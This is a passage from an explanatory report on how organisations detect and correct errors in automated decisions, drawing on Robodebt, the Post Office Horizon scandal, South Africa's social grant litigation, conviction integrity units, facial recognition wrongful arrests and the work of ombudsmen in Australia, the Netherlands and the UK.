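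Declining to appeal can have the same effect. The Australian department disagreed with the tribunal's rulings against averaging but did not appeal them to the tribunal's higher level. The tribunal did not publish its first-level decisions, so the next person with an averaged debt had no way to cite them.

A fault can become public even when a case settles. In Houston, seven teachers and their union challenged the algorithm that the school district used to rate teachers. The district settled after a preliminary ruling went against it, and it abandoned the algorithm. The Amato settlement included a public declaration by the court. Horizon's 2019 settlement came after the trial had finished, too late to prevent the judgment. Banning settlements would make people wait years for money they need now. It would help more to require any public body that settles to state whether it will apply the same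 correction to everyone in the same position.

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that the tribunal's successor publish first-level rulings that involve significant points of law or policy, and that the department set up a system for bringing such rulings to senior officials. Publication would have let lawyers find the other 430 cases. The department's system would have been more useful to the appeals manager, who had 13,000 decisions to get through, but officials could still have chosen to ignore the rulings it brought to them.

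### Presuming that the computer is right

All four organisations assumed that their records were correct. Robodebt's letters required people to account for earnings from as long as five years earlier, although the department's website had told them to keep payslips for six months. Michigan treated a claimant's failure to respond as proof of fraud. According to Amnesty International's 2021 investigation of the Dutch model, officials who checked a high-risk application received no information about why the model had flagged it.

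In England and Wales the assumption is part of the law of evidence. Until 2000, section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 required prosecutors to show that a computer had been working properly before they relied on its records. Parliament repealed the section in 1999 on the advice of the Law Commission, the official law reform body. Courts then returned to an older presumption that a machine was working properly unless someone produced evidence that it wasn't. The change took effect while the Post Office was installing Horizon across the country.

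The case for repeal was sensible. Almost every business record now comes from a computer, and calling a witness to vouch for each till receipt would waste a lot of court time. The witnesses who vouched for computers under section 69 often knew little about how the machines worked. A defendant could still rebut the presumption.

But a defendant usually can't get the evidence needed to rebut it. The error logs for Horizon belonged to Fujitsu and the Post Office, and a subpostmaster who didn't know which bug to look for could hardly ask for the right log. The presumption also confuses how often a system works with how likely it is to be right about a suspicious result. Suppose 10,000 branches balance their accounts once a month, which makes 120,000 balances a year. The software creates a false shortfall in one balance out of 1,000, and 60 people a year really do steal. The software is right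 99.9% of the time, yet it produces 120 false shortfalls against 60 real ones. Two out of three people with a shortfall are innocent. (The figures are invented, but any rare offence combined with a large system gives this kind of result.)

Reform has been slow. The Ministry of Justice opened a call for evidence on the presumption in January 2025, and the presumption was still in force when the call closed that April. The ministry suggested leaving out everyday material such as text messages and digital photographs, and asked how courts should treat software-generated evidence. It asked only about criminal trials, so a reform on those lines would have protected Misra, whom the Post Office prosecuted, but not Castleton, whom it sued. It also wouldn't help someone disputing a benefits debt, where the agency decides first and the person has to challenge the decision afterwards.

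### A challenge still before the courts

The South African government has admitted some errors in its Social Relief of Distress grant but defends the system that makes them. The grant pays R370 (about US$23) a month to roughly eight million people. To vet applicants, software checks government databases and looks for deposits in their bank accounts. The High Court described the vetting as a comparison of records with a fixed income limit of R624 a month, which does not require machine learning. The legal scholar Mark Gaffley explains in *Governments Shouldn't Rely On AI to Decide Who Gets a Social Grant* that a deposit could count as income even if it was a loan or money received for someone else.

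One early warning came in October 2021, when a South African academic research unit reported, after talking to grant officials, that the grant system was using unemployment records that were one to two years old. The unit estimated that the system was wrongly rejecting 4.5 million of 13 million eligible people, or about 35%. It inferred this from the old data and a fast-changing labour market, and nobody had counted individual mistakes. Twala (2025), in *Institute for Economic Justice and Another v Minister of Social Development*, sets out the estimate as part of the case brought by a think tank and a campaign group, #PayTheGrants.

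The same judgment records that approvals fell from 10.9 million to 5.6 million between March and April 2022, when new rules lowered the income limit and made applications online-only. Nearly all of the fall came from people who did not apply, since applications fell from 15.8 million to 8.1 million while the share approved was about 69% in both months. No audit of the automated checks' refusals would have found these people. In June 2022 another group, Black Sash, sued over the lower limit and won a settlement that raised it for everybody, though applications stayed online-only.

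Appeals were of little use because, from August 2021, applicants could not submit new evidence with them. *SRD grant battle reaches Supreme Court of Appeal* (Roberts, 2026) reports the campaigners' claims that the authorities rejected 99% of appeals and that the databases have a 33% error rate. The 1% overturn rate is weak evidence that the first decisions were right, because an appeal repeated much the same test on much the same records.

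In January 2025 the High Court found several of the rules unconstitutional. It required the government to accept applications in person and, according to Fasken's *Breaking barriers* (2025), to let people present new evidence on appeal. According to the Institute for Economic Justice's *SRD appeal hearing set for 25 August* (2026), the court also found that the bank and database checks were unlawful and designed to exclude eligible people. If that is right, wrongful refusals helped the government stay within its budget, and better information about them would not have been enough to change its approach.

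The government appealed. Damons (2026), in *South Africa*, reports that at the hearing on 25 August 2026 the government's lawyer acknowledged that outdated databases could wrongly exclude people, but said those people could appeal and have their information corrected. But the government had conceded in the High Court that the appeal process did not allow further evidence. The lawyer also warned that having humans decide the cases of the 15 million people in the system would cause "administrative paralysis". That is a serious objection to reviewing everyone by hand, but a much weaker objection to letting rejected applicants submit evidence such as a bank statement.

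The Supreme Court of Appeal had still not ruled by 25 November 2026. The delay is now also holding up a planned permanent income support policy, because the finance ministry has insisted that the policy wait for the judgment (Damons, 2026, *Decision on basic income support delayed until court ruling on SRD grant*).

### Is the pattern general?

These cases are well known because they went so badly, so they may give too bleak a picture of how organisations respond to errors. Pi and colleagues' 43 disputes allow a partial test of this. The researchers sorted the responses into six kinds: denying responsibility, denying or playing down the harm, restricting who can challenge and where, defending the algorithm as the right choice, keeping information secret, and making limited or delayed concessions. Most of these responses appear in Robodebt, and they also appear in disputes unrelated to welfare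 debts.

In Arkansas, for example, an algorithm cut the home-care hours of nearly half the disabled people it assessed. State officials pointed out that others had received more hours, and they called the algorithm more objective than human assessors. The state's Supreme Court rejected their argument that people had to exhaust the state's own appeals before going to court. Idaho claimed that its formula for care budgets was a trade secret. Organisations other than governments under budget pressure can also react defensively. A US eating disorders charity initially accused a user of inventing her complaint about its chatbot.

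Pi and colleagues found four disputes that ended within the year they began, including those over the UK exam grades of 2020 and an algorithm that Stanford University used to allocate Covid vaccines. In all four, the harm was immediate and easy to trace to a particular decision, and the organisation had a cheap alternative. British pupils received their grades on the same morning and could compare them with their friends', and the exam boards could use teachers' assessments they already had. By contrast, Robodebt's letters reached separate households over several years, and ending the scheme meant giving up savings that the government had already announced.

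This explanation also fits the large failures. But the study covers only public disputes, so it would have missed a company that found its own error and quietly refunded its customers. The researchers also chose cases for variety and stopped when new ones added nothing to their categories. The Dutch affair is one of the 43 cases, so the study is not a fully independent check. It is good evidence that resistance is common once a dispute has become public, and that resistance weakens when affected people can see one another and organisations would lose little by conceding.

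## What do innocence projects and conviction integrity units teach?

Prosecutors who have convicted the wrong person can be as slow to admit it as the agencies behind Robodebt and Horizon. Isaiah Andrews spent 45 years in an Ohio prison for murdering his wife. A court threw out the conviction in 2020 because the state had never told his lawyers that police had first arrested another man. The county prosecutor tried Andrews again anyway, when he was 83 and had terminal cancer, and the jury acquitted him within an hour. Gottlieb (2026) points out in *The Indelible Flaws of Conviction Integrity Units* that the prosecutor's office already had a team for catching such mistakes.

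That team was a conviction integrity unit, which re-examines its own office's past convictions. Independent innocence organisations, which represent prisoners, and public commissions, which investigate for neither side, do similar work. All three reopen decisions that the legal system treats as settled and look for evidence the prisoner could not get alone. Most people harmed by an AI decision have nobody to do this.

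### From application to court

A prisoner usually approaches an innocence organisation by letter or questionnaire. Its staff look for a claim that he did not commit the crime and for something that might prove it, such as untested DNA. If they take the case, they become his lawyers, and what he tells them is confidential. They trace witnesses, arrange tests and ask a court to overturn the conviction. Getting the prosecution's file can take a lawsuit. Lawyers for Michael Morton, a Texas man, spent years seeking records before he was exonerated, after serving 25 years. Each case takes so much work that these organisations free few people. The Tennessee Innocence Project (2026) freed four people in 2025, which it called a milestone year.

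An integrity unit has the case file from the start, because its own office holds it. The unit does not represent applicants and can use what it finds against them. Gottlieb cites a review of 81 units' policies, which found that 59% accepted only claims of actual innocence, meaning that the person did not commit the crime, and 28% required applicants to give up confidentiality with their earlier lawyers. Some units won't review a case while the applicant has other litigation pending. The unit advises the elected prosecutor, who decides whether to support the claim. A judge usually still has to agree.

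North Carolina set up an independent Innocence Inquiry Commission in 2006. According to the commission's *2025 Annual Report* (2026), its director decides within two weeks whether a claim meets the legal criteria, which include new evidence of innocence. Staff can then subpoena records, take depositions and ask to search evidence stores themselves. The commissioners, who include a judge, a prosecutor, a defence lawyer and a sheriff, hear the strongest cases. If they find enough evidence of innocence, the case goes to three judges, who require clear and convincing proof.

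The Criminal Cases Review Commission has covered England, Wales and Northern Ireland since 1997. It can require the police and other public bodies to hand over records. It sends a case to an appeal court if it sees a "real possibility" that the court would overturn the conviction. The commission must therefore predict what the judges will do, so a court that dislikes reopening cases can make it reluctant to refer them.

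| | Works for | Gets the file by | Who decides to back a claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Innocence organisation | The prisoner | Request or lawsuit | Its own lawyers |
| Integrity unit | The prosecutor | Already having it | The elected prosecutor |
| North Carolina commission | Neither side | Legal powers | The commissioners |
| Criminal Cases Review Commission | Neither side | Legal powers | The commissioners |

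### How many convictions they overturn

The National Registry of Exonerations' *2024 Annual Report* (2025) lists 147 US exonerations in 2024. The people exonerated had spent an average of 13.5 years in prison. Innocence organisations took part in 53 of the cases and conviction integrity units in 62. Both counts include 22 cases where the two worked together, and neither took part in the other 54. The registry acknowledges that some of the exonerations they worked on might have happened without them.

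The registry had logged 97 exonerations for 2025 by 6 April 2026, the lowest total in any of its annual reports since 2013. Levy's *April 14* (2026), a blog post that reprints parts of the new report, shows that the 2024 total has since risen to 158, so the 2025 total will probably rise too. The yearly count fluctuates because one corrupt police officer can account for dozens of drug cases, so the fall is weak evidence that anyone has become worse at finding errors. A companion post, Levy's *April 29; National Registry* (2026), reports that 70 of the 97 cases involved misconduct by police, prosecutors or other officials. A unit that reviews such a case may have to investigate its colleagues.

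Most applicants get no relief. North Carolina's commission has received 4,296 claims since 2007 and held 20 hearings. Its work has led to 16 exonerations, about one for every 270 claims. It rejects more than 60% of claims because the jury already heard the evidence, the complaint is about procedure, or nothing reliable points to innocence. The Criminal Cases Review Commission has historically referred about 3% of its cases to the courts, which have allowed roughly two-thirds of the resulting appeals.

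Integrity units seldom publish comparable figures. The unit in Orange County, New York, had reviewed 35 claims by 2019 and rejected all of them. Philadelphia's unit publishes data on the exonerations it has supported but nothing on more than 600 cases it has turned down. These rates are hard to interpret for the same reason as insurers' overturn rates. A body that accepts one claim in 270 may be receiving few good claims or missing good ones.

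### Houston, Brooklyn and Chicago

Gottlieb found that 45 of the 97 conviction integrity units then operating had never recorded an exoneration. Units had contributed to about 21% of the 3,730 exonerations since 1989. That figure is based on a generous count, because a prosecutor who drops a case after losing every appeal can still get credit for the exoneration.

The figure of 45 is less damning because some units may not have had time to record an exoneration. Gottlieb lists about 40 units that opened in 2018 or later or whose opening date is unknown, and murder exonerations come nearly 20 years after the conviction on average. Lack of time is a poor explanation for the unit in Pima County, Arizona, which has existed since 2014 and has not recorded an exoneration.

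Gottlieb then examined the three units with the most exonerations. Houston's has 181, most of them from two scandals. In the larger one, people pleaded guilty to possessing drugs based on unreliable field tests, and a laboratory later found no illegal substance. About 157 people had cleared their names by 2018. The unit knew of such a case by 2010, but it began looking for others only in 2014, after a newspaper reporter contacted its head. Outside the two scandals, she counts one exoneration since 2012, and the unit has never recorded one for murder.

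Brooklyn's unit has a better reputation, and other offices have copied it. It reviewed the work of 13 former police officers who had committed crimes on duty, and the office moved to dismiss 378 convictions that depended on them. It was much slower to review the work of another detective, whom defendants accused of coercing confessions. His cases make up a third of the borough's exonerations. Defence lawyers had already told the unit about him, but it agreed to a wider review only after a *New York Times* investigation in 2013. Prosecutors kept the list of his cases secret until they sent it to opposing lawyers by mistake in 2024. About 90 people on the list had pleaded guilty. The unit does not automatically review guilty pleas, although about a quarter of exonerated people nationally had pleaded guilty.

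Chicago's conviction integrity unit has recorded 240 exonerations, more than any other. About 200 of them trace to one police sergeant, Ronald Watts, who planted drugs and guns on people at a housing project. Watts went to prison in 2013 for stealing from an FBI informant. The prosecutor's office had a spreadsheet of 500 convictions involving him, but the exonerations began only when an outside lawyer, Joshua Tepfer, started filing motions in 2016. The unit took part in 4 of Cook County's 22 exonerations in 2023, 3 of 18 in 2024 and none of the 12 that Gottlieb counted in 2025.

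Gottlieb attributes these failures to the units' position inside prosecutors' offices, where their lawyers must judge colleagues and sometimes their own bosses. The man who led Brooklyn's unit from 2014 to 2022 had prosecuted cases there for decades, and a court had found in 1998 that he withheld evidence from the defence. The units also work in secret. They need not publish their criteria or explain a rejection, and a 2016 survey found that 70% had no written protocols. Finally, their standards depend on who holds office. Houston's unit adopted a much narrower test after the district attorney who founded it left in 2012, and Chicago's had four heads under one elected prosecutor.

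She also argues that a weak unit can be worse than none. Applicants may have to put other claims on hold while they wait, and a judge may treat a refusal as confirmation of guilt even if the unit barely investigated. An appeal process for automated decisions can similarly make a bad system look fair.

Her evidence that units react to outside pressure is strong, because the pattern recurs in all three cities. Her evidence that they do net harm is weaker, because she chose places with unusually large scandals and nobody knows how many of the Houston defendants would have cleared their names without a unit's support. When a unit stays out of an exoneration, outsiders often can't tell whether it rejected the claim, never saw it, or was still considering it. This supports her complaint about secrecy, but it also makes the units' errors hard to count.

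### Do only insiders have the files?

Supporters of integrity units reply that the evidence is in the prosecutor's office. Barry Scheck, a co-founder of the Innocence Project, argued in 2010 that this made the office the proper place to investigate and correct wrongful convictions. The legal scholars Lissa Griffin and Daisy Mason have since made a similar case about evidence that prosecutors withheld. The argument is serious because officials had withheld favourable evidence in about half of all recorded exonerations, and a defence lawyer can't request a document without knowing that it exists. Subpostmasters faced the same difficulty when they didn't know which Horizon error log to ask for.

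The experience of North Carolina's innocence commission suggests that a reviewer can get access to the files without working for the prosecutor. The commission has found evidence or records in 30 cases where other agencies had concluded that the material was lost or destroyed. In some of those cases, a court had ordered a search and accepted that nothing was left. The commission reports that 80% of its exonerations involved supposedly missing evidence. Its investigations do not always favor the claimant. In 16 cases, DNA tests done under its federal grants supported the conviction.

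A Chicago case is the closest thing to a direct comparison of reviewers. The conviction integrity unit there re-examined Kevin Jackson's murder conviction and saw no reason to change the office's position. It then emerged that a prosecutor in the unit was married to the detective accused of coercing the witnesses. Special prosecutors reviewed the case again and found that the unit had not questioned two key witnesses or asked the detectives how they took the statements. They saw an "unacceptably high likelihood" that Jackson was innocent. An appeal court overturned the conviction in 2024, and the state dropped the case. This is only one case, but both reviews examined the same conviction, and the main difference was who carried them out.

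Scheck has recommended that units send allegations against their own office's prosecutors to an independent authority, but Gottlieb came across only two instances of this.

An independent body with the power to obtain files can still fail to correct an error. Andrew Malkinson served 17 years for a rape in Greater Manchester that he did not commit. By 2007 scientists had found another man's DNA on the victim's clothing. The Criminal Cases Review Commission, which has both independence and that power, declined to order more tests and rejected his application in 2012, then rejected a second one in 2020. A small charity called Appeal then obtained new DNA evidence, the commission referred the case, and the court quashed the conviction in July 2023.

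A 2024 review by the barrister Chris Henley concluded that the Criminal Cases Review Commission (CCRC) had missed chances to put the case right years earlier. The CCRC's chair resigned in January 2025, and that May a parliamentary committee called for thorough reform. The government appointed Vera Baird, a former victims' commissioner, as interim chair to examine how the CCRC worked. The Law Commission provisionally proposed replacing the "real possibility" test, so that the CCRC would refer a case when the CCRC itself thought the conviction might be unsafe.

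Malkinson's case suggests that even a reviewer with good powers needs an outsider who can show when it is wrong. Public commissions are also politically vulnerable. North Carolina's senate voted in 2025 to abolish the state's commission, although the commission was still operating in January 2026. Gottlieb is wary of using that commission as a model, because exoneration is harder to obtain through it than through any unit she studied, and applicants must waive legal protections.

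### When a false face match leads to an arrest

Facial recognition errors have led to wrongful accusations. The software compares an image of a suspect with a database of photographs and ranks the closest matches. If it mistakes one stranger for another once in a million comparisons, a search of 10 million photographs will produce about ten false matches, whether or not the offender is in the database. Police may then show a witness the top match in a photo line-up. But that person is there because they resemble the suspect, so the witness may well make the same mistake.

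Detroit police arrested Robert Williams in January 2020 on suspicion of stealing watches, after facial recognition software matched his driving licence photograph to a blurry image from a shop camera. A security contractor who had not seen the theft then picked him out of a line-up. During questioning, Williams held the image next to his face, and a detective conceded that the computer must have got it wrong. The city settled his lawsuit in 2024 for $300,000. Detroit police may no longer arrest anyone on a face match alone, or on a match followed only by a line-up. The city also agreed to audit cases since 2017 in which officers used the technology to get an arrest warrant.

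CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition* reports more than a dozen such arrests in recent years. The Florida man appears to be the one suing several agencies in ABC News' *Man sues law enforcement* (2026). Angela Lipps spent six months in jail, according to TechSpot's *Grandmother jailed for six months after facial recognition mistake*. US marshals arrested her at gunpoint in Tennessee in July 2025 while she was looking after four young children. She is seeking $10 million from the city of Fargo, North Dakota, and one of its detectives.

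A Tennessee woman's complaint alleges that police treated a facial recognition match as sufficient grounds for arrest without corroborating it (McConvey, 2026, *False FRT match prompts lawsuit from Tennessee woman*). Independent records cleared her, according to *Facial Recognition Technology* (2026), an article from CaraComp, which sells facial recognition software. The police deny wrongdoing, according to CaraComp's *Facial Recognition False Arrest* (2026).

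A rule that police may treat a face recognition match only as a lead does not seem to be enough to prevent wrongful arrests. Alain Vizcay Osorio's lawsuit says the police department in Florence, Kentucky, already had such a rule when a detective arrested him for cheque fraud in 2024. Prosecutors dropped the charges after Osorio showed he had not been at the bank. ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) reports that a federal judge refused to dismiss his case in November 2026. The judge held that the constitution forbids arrests based on "an uncorroborated conclusion by AI", and that the detective could not claim immunity at this stage. The detective denies wrongdoing.

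The ruling could work where the department's policy did not, because an officer who ignores it may have to pay damages. The judge also thought Osorio's arrest warrant might never have been issued if the detective had fully explained how he identified Osorio. Requiring police to tell the judge about a face match when they apply for a warrant would therefore give someone a chance to question the match before the arrest. New Jersey lawmakers are considering a bill to limit the use of face matches in arrest warrants.

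Williams and Osorio could both show that police had the wrong man, one by his appearance and the other by his whereabouts. Someone who was at home alone on the day of the crime has much less evidence to offer. An innocent person may also plead guilty if the prosecutor offers immediate release in return, as many did in Houston after the drug tests. The known cases are therefore likely to be the ones that were easiest to disprove. An audit like Detroit's can look for the others if it includes people who pleaded guilty and if police recorded when they used the software.

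### Would this work for AI decisions?

An integrity unit for AI decisions would re-examine cases that the ordinary appeal process had missed or got wrong. Experience with convictions suggests it should have a legal right to the file, whoever holds it. For Nadia, the refused borrower, the file would include the data the bank used, the model's output and, if the fault might be in the model, the provider's records. A team inside the bank could get most of this easily, but it would depend on the people whose decisions it was criticising. An outside body with the power to demand records looks better, as long as somebody checks that it uses that power.

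Publishing the screening criteria would also work well for a body that reviews AI decisions. Applicants could see what evidence to send, and outsiders would notice if the body quietly adopted a narrower test, as Houston's unit did. It should also publish its rejections, with personal details removed. Philadelphia's figures show why, since a list of successes doesn't show whether the unit is turning away good claims.

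The number of cases is a much bigger problem. North Carolina's commission has 13 staff and receives about 236 claims a year, or 18 per staff member. At that rate, reviewing the 3.6 million unappealed Medicare Advantage denials from 2024 in a year would take 200,000 people. The commission also turns away most claims without a full investigation. A unit for AI decisions would have to choose cases for what they might reveal about the system. Because software repeats its faults, the unit could investigate one suspicious refusal in depth, establish why it happened, and require the deployer to find the other decisions affected by the same fault.

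AI cases also usually have lower stakes than wrongful convictions. Lawyers and students will work for years to free someone from a life sentence, and successful claims can bring large payments. Exonerated Americans have received more than $4.6 billion since 1989. Nobody will work for years on a dispute over a mobile phone contract worth €10 a month. Defendants in serious criminal cases also generally have a right to a lawyer, and a trial leaves a transcript and exhibits. A rejected job applicant usually has no lawyer, and the employer may have kept only a score. A unit that reviews AI decisions would need to represent people or pay someone else to do so, and it could achieve little unless deployers had to keep records.

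Innocence is the hardest concept to apply to AI decisions. DNA can sometimes settle whether a man committed a robbery, even decades later, but no such test can show whether Nadia would have repaid her loan. The analogy is closest where a system accuses someone of something, as with benefit fraud, cheating in an exam or a face match. For other decisions, the unit would need a way to identify errors without proving what the right answer was.

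Some prosecutors already seek to overturn convictions without proof of innocence. About 28% of the units in the policy review considered the interests of justice, and Gottlieb endorses guidance that prosecutors should seek to overturn a conviction once they lose faith in it. Brooklyn applied that approach to the 378 convictions without declaring anyone innocent. This allowed the office to act on hundreds of cases together, but it made compensation much harder to get. An AI unit could cancel a batch of decisions when it no longer trusts the data or model behind them, but it would still need a separate way to work out who had lost money.

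No one appears to have developed a proposal for an integrity unit covering AI decisions in general. Detroit's audit comes close for one technology, but it exists only because Williams sued, and it ends when the police have reviewed the old warrants. A permanent unit could begin with fraud accusations by public agencies. The harm is often serious, the person either broke the rules or didn't, and the state can already order its own departments to open their files.

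## What can an ombudsman do that an appeal cannot?

Many countries already have ombudsmen, independent officials who investigate complaints about public bodies or, in some industries, private companies, usually for free. A court generally relies on the two sides to produce the evidence, but an ombudsman's staff look for it themselves and can usually require an agency to hand over documents. According to the Queensland Law Handbook (2016), someone who complains to Australia's Commonwealth Ombudsman needn't say why a decision was wrong, because working that out is the ombudsman's job. The ombudsman can also investigate when nobody has complained.

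This matters most when the affected person can't see the error. Magnetic Community News reports that the Commonwealth Ombudsman found two agencies had been misapplying the law, and pointed out that people who don't know about such a mistake can't make an informed choice about seeking a review.

Appeals also cover only the decisions that the law makes appealable. Australian jobseekers can lose their benefits after a contractor records five demerits against them and an official judges them capable of the tasks they were set. They can't appeal against either step. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Fairness in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) examined the whole process. It found that in one three-month period officials decided that 51% of the jobseekers they assessed were not capable of the tasks contractors had set. Most of these jobseekers had disclosed new information. Those less able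 to speak up for themselves were presumably more likely to be penalised.

A tribunal can change a decision, which most public-sector ombudsmen can't do, but it can take a long time. *An Australian's Struggle for Support in a System Primed to Punish* (O'Donovan, 2026) describes a man who lost his jobseeker payment in July 2025 and waited until July 2026 for a tribunal's decision.

### Binding rulings and case fees

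Unlike many ombudsmen, the UK's Financial Ombudsman Service can make binding decisions on complaints about banks, insurers and other financial firms. If the customer accepts its final decision, the firm must comply. A customer who rejects the decision can still go to court.

The service also charges firms for each case, win or lose. In 2025–26 the fee was £650 after a firm's first three cases of the year. Let A be the compensation a customer wants, F the fee, and p the chance that the firm loses. Settling before the case reaches the ombudsman costs the firm A. Fighting costs F + pA. Leaving aside staff time, settling is cheaper if:

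A < F / (1 − p)

Because firms pay the fee whether they win or lose, a firm with a 35% chance of losing saves money by settling any claim under £1,000. Even with a 10% chance of losing, it saves money by settling claims under about £720. The fee gets small complaints resolved quickly, including some the firm would have won. If only losing firms paid, the thresholds would fall to £350 and about £70, and the pressure to settle would fall mainly on firms with bad cases. But the service would then earn more by ruling against firms, which would make it hard to trust.

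The fee also gives a firm a reason to fix its software. If 2,000 customers take complaints about a lending model to the ombudsman, the lender owes £1.3 million in fees before it pays any compensation. Online platforms in the EU also pay for each outside dispute, but they can ignore the ruling. A fee would probably put less pressure on a government department, because taxpayers would cover it. The ombudsman's fee also encourages claims companies to file complaints in bulk, and since April 2025 the service has charged them too.

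### Two warnings in 2017

Richard Glenn, the acting Commonwealth Ombudsman, began investigating Robodebt in January 2017 and reported that April. He found that the online system was hard to use, that the department had communicated badly with customers and staff, and that these problems had affected the quality of decisions (Commonwealth Ombudsman, *Ombudsman publishes report on Centrelink’s automated debt system*, 2017). His report, *Centrelink’s automated debt raising and recovery system* (2017), made eight recommendations about usability, transparency and fairness, and the department agreed to all of them.

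But Glenn also called the system "capable of accurately calculating the debt", as Computerworld's *Ombudsman* (2017) reported. That was true only if people supplied their fortnightly earnings, and he did not say whether the law allowed averaging when they didn't. Two years later, the Commonwealth Ombudsman (2019) checked on the eight recommendations and was pleased to find "significant progress". Seven months after that, the government stopped relying on averaging alone.

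The royal commission concluded in 2023 that the 2017 investigation "did more harm than good". According to The Canberra Times' *Doubts over robodebt lawfulness should have been obvious*, the commission found that Glenn's report had given the scheme "a veneer of legitimacy" and its supporters a defence against critics. The commission thought Glenn should have kept a passage on legality that had appeared in a draft, even though he had taken none of the available steps to get the question settled.

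Officials had also misled the ombudsman. The National Anti-Corruption Commission (2026) examined stages of the scheme, including the officials' dealings with the ombudsman, and found that two people had engaged in corrupt conduct. Canberra Daily's *Revealed* reports that one was a former deputy secretary who had misled the ombudsman's investigation. The commission referred neither person to prosecutors because it lacked enough admissible evidence.

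The Dutch ombudsman, Reinier van Zutphen, said plainly that the authorities had done wrong. His investigators' report, *Geen powerplay maar fair play* ("no power play but fair play"; van den Berg, Alhadjri and Mulder, 2017), found that the tax authority had been disproportionately harsh to 232 families, all using the same childminding agency, whose childcare allowance it stopped in 2014. The report covered how officials had stopped the payments, not the authority's risk-scoring model.

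The ombudsman recommended an apology and compensation in August 2017. By September, civil servants were advising the junior finance minister on the legal consequences of apologising, according to the Ministerie van Financiën's *Rapport Nationale ombudsman over gastouderopvang* (2017). The Belastingdienst replied formally in November with *Uw rapport "Geen powerplay maar fair play"* (2017). It later conceded that it should have checked whether the families were entitled to the money before cutting them off. The Belastingdienst's *Geen powerplay maar fair play* (2018) shows that the ombudsman was still asking in April 2018 what had happened about the apologies.

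One member of the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament, counted five years, six sets of parliamentary questions, reports from the ombudsman and the children's ombudsman, and a cancelled debate before an apology came. Compensation took longer. In 2019 the highest administrative court found that one family had been unable to pay for childcare because the authority had suddenly stopped its allowance. Van Zutphen then repeated his 2017 recommendation, by then for 235 families, according to Nextens. He had been right about the remedy, but his investigation covered fewer than 1% of the parents the government has since recognised as victims.

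### Asking whether the software was lawful

People complained to the New South Wales Ombudsman that they had found their bank accounts empty. The state's revenue office can order a bank to hand over money from the account of someone with unpaid fines. It had automated these orders with rule-based software, and their number rose from fewer than 7,000 in 2010–11 to more than 1.6 million in 2018–19. After the ombudsman raised the complaints, the revenue office began leaving a minimum balance in each account and used a machine learning model to screen out vulnerable people.

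The ombudsman also asked a senior barrister whether the process was legal. The law required an official to be satisfied of certain things before making an order, and the barrister advised that software could not form that judgement on the official's behalf. In 2019 the revenue office had added an employee who approved orders in large batches, but the barrister doubted that this was enough.

The ombudsman published the advice in November 2021, and the revenue office changed its process again in March 2022. In 2024 the ombudsman formally found that the process had been unlawful for the six years before that change. The finding was about how the office took the money, and many of the people may well have owed it. Like Glenn, he had no power to bind an agency.

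### Payments cancelled after the law had changed

The Commonwealth Ombudsman, by then Iain Anderson, was much blunter. His report *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) found that, by July 2024, software had unlawfully cancelled the payments of 964 jobseekers. Each of them lost at least four weeks' income. Until April 2022, Australian law said that the government "must" cancel the payment of a jobseeker who persistently missed appointments or other obligations without a reasonable excuse. Parliament changed this to "may", so that an official could consider whether cancellation was appropriate, for example when someone had missed a morning appointment but turned up later that day. The software, which followed fixed rules, went on cancelling payments as soon as an official recorded that there was no excuse.

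Anderson's staff traced the mistake through correspondence that no jobseeker would have known to ask for. The employment department's policy staff had assumed its lawyers knew the cancellations were automatic, while the lawyers had assumed the policy staff understood the amendment. Services Australia, the agency that makes the payments, asked about the removal of "must" and described a meeting on the draft as "critically important". It raised no further concerns after the department said procedures would stay the same. Later quality checks compared decisions with the department's own rules, so they couldn't show that the rules were out of date.

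Outside lawyers warned the department in September 2023, but it took almost ten months to pause the cancellations and did not brief the ombudsman until November 2024. Anderson concluded that the department had passed the risk to jobseekers. He made seven recommendations, including a plan for finding and correcting such errors on a large scale. The department accepted all seven in DEWR's *Secretary's statement in response to the Ombudsman's report* (2025).

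The Commonwealth Ombudsman then checked how the department was repaying people. By December 2025, 604 people had received an average of about A$1,445. But the department compensated only those who, in its view, would have kept their payments under a lawful decision. It asked the others for more information about events up to three years earlier, and only 54 people had provided any. The Ombudsman found this approach neither fair nor reasonable, because the agencies had made the error.

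The department accepted the new recommendations that concerned it, and the government announced A$44 million for the system. Most of the money was for human decision-makers, according to *Welfare advocates criticise federal government response to report* (The Point, 2026). The department resumed cancelling payments on 26 October 2026. *Advocacy organisations alarmed by return of Centrelink payment cancellations* (The Antipoverty Centre, 2026) reports that welfare groups on the department's own advisory panel objected that it had not answered their questions. In one year before the pause, the government had cancelled more than 80,000 payments under the same rules, so the 964 cases were a small part of the system.

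### The aged-care algorithm

On the day the cancellations resumed, the ombudsman published a report on another system, the Integrated Assessment Tool. Since November 2025 the tool has helped decide how much government-funded home care older Australians receive. *Aged care single assessment system*, from the Australian National Audit Office, describes it as a rules-based algorithm. Assessors visit the person and enter what they find, but they can't change the result.

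People could ask for a review. According to the Aged Care Guide, reviewers upheld 92 decisions and changed or set aside 132, which was 59% of the cases they decided on the merits. Another 215 people withdrew. The reviews did not give assessors back the power to overrule the tool.

The ombudsman announced an investigation in April 2026. Critics objected that he was examining complaints about the tool and not the algorithm itself, according to HelloCare's *Ombudsman investigating complaints about aged care tool* (2026). In his October report, he still found that the department had administered the system unreasonably, and he called for a human override, EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026) reports. The government expects to open a review route for exceptional circumstances in January 2027. A Senate committee went further in November and called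 for immediate legislation to let assessors overrule the tool, according to Yesil (2026), in *Australia Senate Demands Aged Care Algorithm Overhaul*.

| | Problem began | Ombudsman reported | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | 2015 | April 2017 | Continued until court cases in 2019 |
| Dutch childcare benefits | 2014 | August 2017 | Government conceded the wrong in 2019 |
| New South Wales fines | 2016 | November 2021 | Process changed in March 2022 |
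| Jobseeker cancellations | April 2022 | August 2025 | Already paused in July 2024; resumed October 2026 |
| Aged-care assessments | November 2025 | October 2026 | Limited review route due January 2027 |

### Why the 2017 reports did not stop the harm

Glenn depended on the department to explain its own scheme, and some of its officials deceived him. Parliament has since tried to make such deception harder. According to Fellows, in *Bills Digest No. 22, 2024-25*, a law in force since February 2025 requires agency heads and their staff to use their best endeavours to help the ombudsman, and gives the ombudsman wider access to records. The former attorney-general Dreyfus announced that it also makes withholding assistance an offence. These powers would have helped Glenn only if he had used them to investigate whether the scheme was legal.

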